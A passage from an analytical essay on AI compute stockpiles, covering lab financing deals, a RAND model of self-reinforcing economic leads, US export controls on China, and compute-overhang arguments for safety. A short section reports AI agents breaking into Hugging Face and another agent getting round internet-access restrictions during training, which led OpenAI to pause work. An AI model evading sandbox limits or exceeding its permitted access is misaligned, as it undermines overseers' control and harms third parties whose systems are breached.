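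Anthropic has nevertheless agreed to spend an average of $40 billion a year with Google alone, more than it was earning when it expanded the deal in April 2026. Computing's *Anthropic commits to $200bn spending on Google Cloud over five years* reports that the company expected revenue of $18 billion in 2026 and $55 billion in 2027. It already knew when it expanded the deal that the 2026 forecast was too low, because its annualised revenue had reached $30 billion by the end of March, according to Epoch AI.

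Epoch AI describes how Anthropic passed part of the risk to others. A company set up for the purpose is borrowing $34.5 billion to buy Google TPUs, which Anthropic will lease for five years. Broadcom, which supplies the chips, has promised to cover most of the losses on $30 billion of the debt if Anthropic stops paying, up to a reported $29 billion. Lenders accepted 5.75% interest on the largest part of that $30 billion but wanted 8.5% on the $4.5 billion without Broadcom's support. The unsupported debt is also repaid last, so Broadcom's promise was worth at most 2.75 percentage points of interest to them. Google has given similar support to the data centres.

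Repaying the whole sum in five equal yearly payments at about 6% interest would cost Anthropic roughly $8 billion a year. Its annualised revenue was about $9 billion at the end of 2025, shortly before lenders agreed to much of the financing. Their willingness to lend suggests that money is available for stockpiles, but it depended heavily on two suppliers that profit when Anthropic uses more TPUs. Lenders have been less generous to others, such as CoreWeave, whose borrowing costs have risen sharply.

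OpenAI is making a larger bet. It planned to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, and it forecasts that its data centres will reach "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027, up from 1.9 gigawatts in 2025. If that means 12 gigawatts, a full year's rent would be $120 billion to $156 billion at the podcast's prices. OpenAI's annualised revenue was just over $40 billion in August 2026, so it must grow very quickly or keep raising money from investors.

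Meta is safer than Anthropic and OpenAI because it can use spare chips for advertising. For the other two, stockpiling too early could be worse than not stockpiling at all. If Anthropic defaulted on its TPU lease, Broadcom could take over the lease or have the racks sold. A lab that ran out of money a year before AI could do the research would lose its chips just before they became most valuable.

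## Can a compute lead last, and how might governments respond?

Whoever has the most chips when AI starts doing the research may not stay ahead, because rivals can copy methods, distil models and build up their own hardware. In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Sytsma (2026) examines when an early lead in AGI fades and when it keeps growing.

Sytsma defines a decisive economic advantage as a self-reinforcing lead that grows until the follower has no realistic way to restore the balance in time to matter. The advantage is in resources, so it doesn't mean the leader can force others to obey. It may end, for example after a large outside shock.

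### How a lead could feed itself

Sytsma's model compares a leading and a following bloc of countries. It tracks the gap between them in the quality of their technology (x), in how widely they use AI (z) and in hardware (h). Each gap is a difference in logarithms, so zero means the two are level. Once any initial head start has faded, the gaps change as follows:

change in x = λx × x + β × (the gap in AI use that hardware allows)

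change in z = λz × z + ρ × x − τ × (z − h)

change in h = λh × h + μ × (the income gap)

The term with τ applies only when the leader lacks the hardware to use AI as widely as it wants (z > h). Each λ describes how a gap would change by itself. At a λ of −0.14, copying and catching up would halve the gap in about five years. The other numbers measure how much the leader learns from using AI (β), how much improvements in AI increase its use (ρ), and how strongly extra income turns into hardware (μ).

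Even if each gap tends to close by itself, the lead grows if βρ is greater than λx × λz, provided there is enough hardware. When hardware is short and investment responds quickly, the lead grows if βμ is greater than λx × (λh + μ). The table applies both tests to two of Sytsma's examples.

| | "Stable gap" | "Development flywheel" |
|---|---|---|
| Each λ | −0.15 | −0.2 |
| β, ρ and μ | 0.2, 0.4 and 0.05 | 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 |
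| With enough hardware | 0.08 > 0.0225, so the lead grows | 0.81 > 0.04, so the lead grows |
| With too little hardware | 0.01 < 0.015, so the lead fades | 0.09 > 0.02, so the lead grows |

In the stable-gap example, a stockpile could make a fading lead grow, but only until the leader was using all the extra chips. The lead would then fade again because the leader's income buys new hardware too slowly. The flywheel example avoids this by setting μ at 0.1. Sytsma compares that level to a wartime effort that puts about 10% of GDP into AI infrastructure. With the other numbers unchanged, μ would have to be at least 0.036, or roughly 3.6% of GDP, to keep the lead from fading. Sytsma puts present spending at a few tenths of a per cent of GDP.

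The lead can also grow without any of this if λx is positive, meaning better AI helps the leader improve its AI faster than the follower can catch up. Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with random values. After 20 years, the leader's income was at least 100 times the follower's in 51% of the runs. The lead was fading in 21%. In the other 28% it was growing, but the leader was only about 30% richer on average.

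The 51% is a poor guide to how likely such an outcome is, because it depends on the range Sytsma chose for λx. Sytsma drew λx evenly from −0.3 to 0.5, so it was positive in about five-eighths of the runs. About 78% of those runs reached a hundredfold gap, compared with about 5% of the others. The result therefore depends mostly on whether the leader can keep its research gains to itself. To get the upper limit of 0.5, Sytsma assumed that a quarter of the leader's gain from faster software progress would not spread to the follower, but nobody has measured that share.

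### What would break the loop?

Sytsma also tested what the follower could do once the leader was five times as rich. Denial means restricting the leader's chips and supply chains to slow its AI progress and hardware expansion. Containment means keeping the leader's AI out of other countries' markets. The table shows how often each response prevented a hundredfold gap.

| Follower's response | λx positive | λx negative |
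|---|---|---|
| Medium denial | 6% | 68% |
| Strong denial | 12% | 93% |
| Strong containment | 1% | 19% |

The last column covers only about 80 runs. When λx was positive, acting earlier helped, but even then strong denial prevented only about a quarter of the hundredfold gaps. Slow investment delays a growing lead but doesn't stop it. Sytsma concludes that governments should prepare responses in advance and watch how strongly use, learning and investment reinforce one another.

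The model fits countries better than laboratories, because a laboratory shares suppliers with its rivals and its researchers can leave. The model also assumes that AI can replace all human labour and works reliably, with no accidents or loss of control. Sytsma notes that if followers caught up faster as the gap widened, a growing lead would eventually level off, though perhaps at a very large size.

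### Having chips and being able to make them

A country with more chips can lose its lead if a rival makes them faster. Suppose country A has 1 million chips and makes 100,000 a year, while country B has 200,000 and makes 500,000 a year. B catches up in two years.

Frontier laboratories don't manufacture chips, so they can lead only in the chips they hold or have ordered. Countries can also lead in production. The United States has about 16 times as much AI compute as China, but 80,000 Hours estimates that it makes about 50 times as much. The production figure presumably includes the chips that TSMC makes in Taiwan for American companies. If the United States lost access to TSMC's factories there, its lead in production would largely disappear, and the chips it already had would become much more valuable.

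China's main difficulty is high-bandwidth memory. Only about 16% of Huawei's AI chips in 2026 use Chinese-made memory, and the rest depend on stockpiles, smuggling or slower substitutes. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei in 2026, and will have 11 times as much in 2028 as Chinese production grows. Over the same period, Nvidia's advantage in computing power per gigabyte of memory rises from nearly threefold to ninefold. Together, these figures put Nvidia's total computing power at roughly 200 times Huawei's in 2026 and 100 times in 2028. Huawei hopes to improve its chips by stacking circuits vertically, but the first chip made this way won't arrive until 2030.

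Epoch AI's study of Huawei's Horinger data centre shows how quickly one Chinese site can grow. Epoch uses satellite images to judge when each building starts operating, for instance by looking for signs that cooling fans are turning.

| Date | Latest building to start | Total H100-equivalents | Power for computing equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | Building 1 | 19,000 | 42 megawatts |
| May 2026 | Building 4 | 41,000 | 87 megawatts |
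| August 2026 | Building 5 | 81,000 | 170 megawatts |
| December 2026 (estimate) | Building 2 | 104,000 | 216 megawatts |
| February 2028 (estimate) | Building 6 | 141,000 | 351 megawatts |

Horinger's compute grew more than fourfold in the 14 months to August 2026, but Epoch expects it to grow only 1.7-fold in the next 18. If the world's stock keeps growing 2.6-fold a year, it will grow about fourfold over those 18 months. Building 6 would provide little more than half as much compute per watt as Building 5, which suggests that Huawei's next chips won't solve the problem. Huawei can evidently put up buildings and power them. One unconfirmed report says the campus could eventually have 50 buildings, but they would need far more chips than Huawei can now make.

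### Export controls in late 2026

The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022 to limit how much compute China can accumulate. Controls on sales take time to work because chips already in China keep running. Chinese firms also still get American chips by buying some legally, smuggling others, and renting them abroad. Renting is the largest source, and ByteDance, for example, runs a cluster of Nvidia's best chips in Norway. 80,000 Hours expects these sources to provide about two-thirds of China's AI compute by the end of 2027.

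In November 2026 the Commerce Department acted to limit how much computing power Chinese companies can rent abroad. The Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) explains that suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre abroad that gives Chinese companies more than a set amount of computing power. The limit is equivalent to about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The 300 servers that four Chinese engineers rented in Malaysia would be well over the limit if each held the usual eight chips. If a data centre won't say who its customers are, the law presumes that the supplier knows it needs a licence.

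The rule has gaps, however. It exempts computing for commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose posts on social media, and officials will decide on licences case by case. Its effect also depends on how much computing power China rents abroad. In *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*, Singh cites an Institute for Progress estimate that chips rented abroad could make up a quarter of China's AI compute by the end of 2026 and a third a year later.

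If China lost that quarter and the sixteenfold estimate includes it, the gap would grow to about 21-fold. By the formula used earlier for the lag between developers, that would put China about 14 months behind instead of 13. A 50-fold gap, matching the difference in production, would put it about 18 months behind. The rule might have a larger effect than this, because rented chips are often the newest, and laboratories may depend on them for their largest training runs.

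Congress may tighten export controls further. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that leaders of both chambers had agreed by 3 December to add three bills to the annual defence act, which had not yet passed. One would stop sales to China of chips as good as Nvidia's Blackwell for at least 18 months. Another would require a way to track chips sent abroad, and the third would tighten controls on the machines that make chips. Nvidia had already stopped selling China the H200, the most advanced chip it could license for sale there.

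President Trump's position is less strict. He suggested in November that China might be able to buy Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they were no longer the most advanced, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*. The controls would then delay China's access by one or two chip generations.

Critics argue that keeping Nvidia out of China gives Huawei a protected home market where it can grow and improve its chips. The Business Times' *Nvidia’s scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls* calls this the strongest argument against the controls. The argument is serious over ten years but weaker over the next two, because Huawei is short of memory rather than customers. Beijing has also protected Huawei's home market, by telling Chinese AI companies to hold off buying Nvidia's H200 when Washington allowed its sale.

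Sytsma's results for denial don't show whether American controls will work, because in the model the follower restricts the leader. China would be the follower here, and it has some means of restricting the United States. NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* reports that Beijing threatened countermeasures after the November rule. China had suspended a ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, and the suspension was due to expire later that month.

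### When the holder can't use its chips

Governments can control chips long after someone has bought them. Under the November rule, data centres that already provided large amounts of computing to Chinese firms had 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence. An operator may also need a licence to start serving such a firm with chips already on site, according to Kasanmascheff (2026), *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*. A Chinese laboratory could therefore lose rented capacity even if it had paid for years in advance and the owner wanted to keep it as a customer.

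American laboratories face similar risks at home. The Defense Production Act lets the president require companies to put government orders first, which could include orders for computing time. If the government came to see automated research as a matter of national security, a large private stock of chips would be an obvious target for it to take over. Owning chips removes the risk of losing a lease on them, but a utility or local authority can still refuse the power to run them.

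A laboratory may also have to pause its own work. In August 2026, after its agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some reinforcement learning on its newest models. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* says the company also delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. In September, an agent got round restrictions on internet access during training. OpenAI then said it would pause the rest of the training, testing and tool use of its most capable models, the Press Trust of India reported.

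The September pause is the more worrying example for a laboratory that relies on automated researchers. These systems need tools to write code and run experiments, so a similar pause would stop the best of them no matter how many chips the laboratory had. The laboratory could still use its chips to serve customers or run older models, but a rival with fewer chips and better safeguards could get more research done in the meantime.

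### Would a large stock make AI safer?

A large stock of chips leaves people less time to react when a model gains a dangerous ability. In the earlier example, a laboratory with 170,000 H100-equivalents to spare could run about 300,000 automated researchers as soon as it had a good enough model. If it had 17,000 H100-equivalents to spare and its compute quadrupled each year, it would need about 20 months to reach 300,000 researchers. During that time, its staff could find faults in the first copies and governments could decide what to do.

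This compute-overhang argument applies to any large fleet of chips, including those not meant for automated research. A laboratory that bought chips to serve customers could switch many of them to research just as suddenly, so banning stockpiles would do little unless ordinary fleets were also smaller.

Pausing research can also create an overhang. If laboratories stopped training new models for two years while the stock of chips grew 2.6-fold a year, they would restart with nearly seven times as much hardware. Progress could be much faster after the pause than before it. A slowdown meant to give people time would therefore have to limit chips as well as training, or leave some limits on chip use in place afterward.

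But the same chips could also run automated safety research. Anthropic's agents used $18,000 of compute in their supervision experiment, enough to rent one H100 for about nine months at recent prices, so a frontier laboratory could afford thousands of such projects. Checking that the results hold for full-sized models takes far more compute, and people still have to decide whether to trust those results.

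A laboratory also has to be willing to use its chips for safety research when it could use them to get ahead. OpenAI promised its Superalignment team 20% of the compute the company had secured by July 2023, but Fortune reported in May 2024 that the team never received it. Such a promise gives little assurance if the laboratory can take the chips back whenever it wants them for a product, and competition would be strongest just when automated safety research became useful.

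A compute lead could also make slowing down less risky. 80,000 Hours argues that China keeps up partly by using American chips and models, so the United States could gain time for safety work by restricting access to them. The argument is strongest for a delay shorter than China's current lag, since a longer one would depend on how much further tighter controls could set China back. The United States would also have to spend the extra time on safety rather than on extending its lead.

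If both countries agreed to slow down, large data centres would be easier to check than small ones. Epoch could follow the construction of Horinger from satellite images, and the proposed American tracking law could help locate exported chips. But neither method would show whether the chips were being used to serve customers or to do AI research. To find that out, inspectors would need access to the sites or to records of what the chips were doing. If Byrnes is right that a powerful AI could run on a single gaming GPU, inspectors who only counted chips in large data centres would miss the most important work.

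### Could anyone else hold a reserve?

Few people have proposed that safety organisations or smaller countries hold reserves of compute to use once AI systems can do research, and cost is one likely reason. At $26,000 each, 10,000 H100s would cost $260 million, not including the building and electricity, and would equal only 0.6% of OpenAI's compute at the end of 2025.

A safety organisation would also need a model good enough to do the research. If the leading laboratory kept its best model private, the organisation could run only an older or open one. A contract guaranteeing access to that private model and a fixed share of the laboratory's chips might be more useful to the organisation than owning chips, provided the laboratory couldn't cancel the contract.

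Smaller countries have more money, but they may need American permission to import advanced chips. Since November, suppliers have needed a licence to send these chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil, unless the user is an American company that meets reporting rules. The United Arab Emirates has better terms, because American officials presume they will approve most of its licences. Any of these governments could build a reserve of American chips, but the United States could limit how fast it grew.
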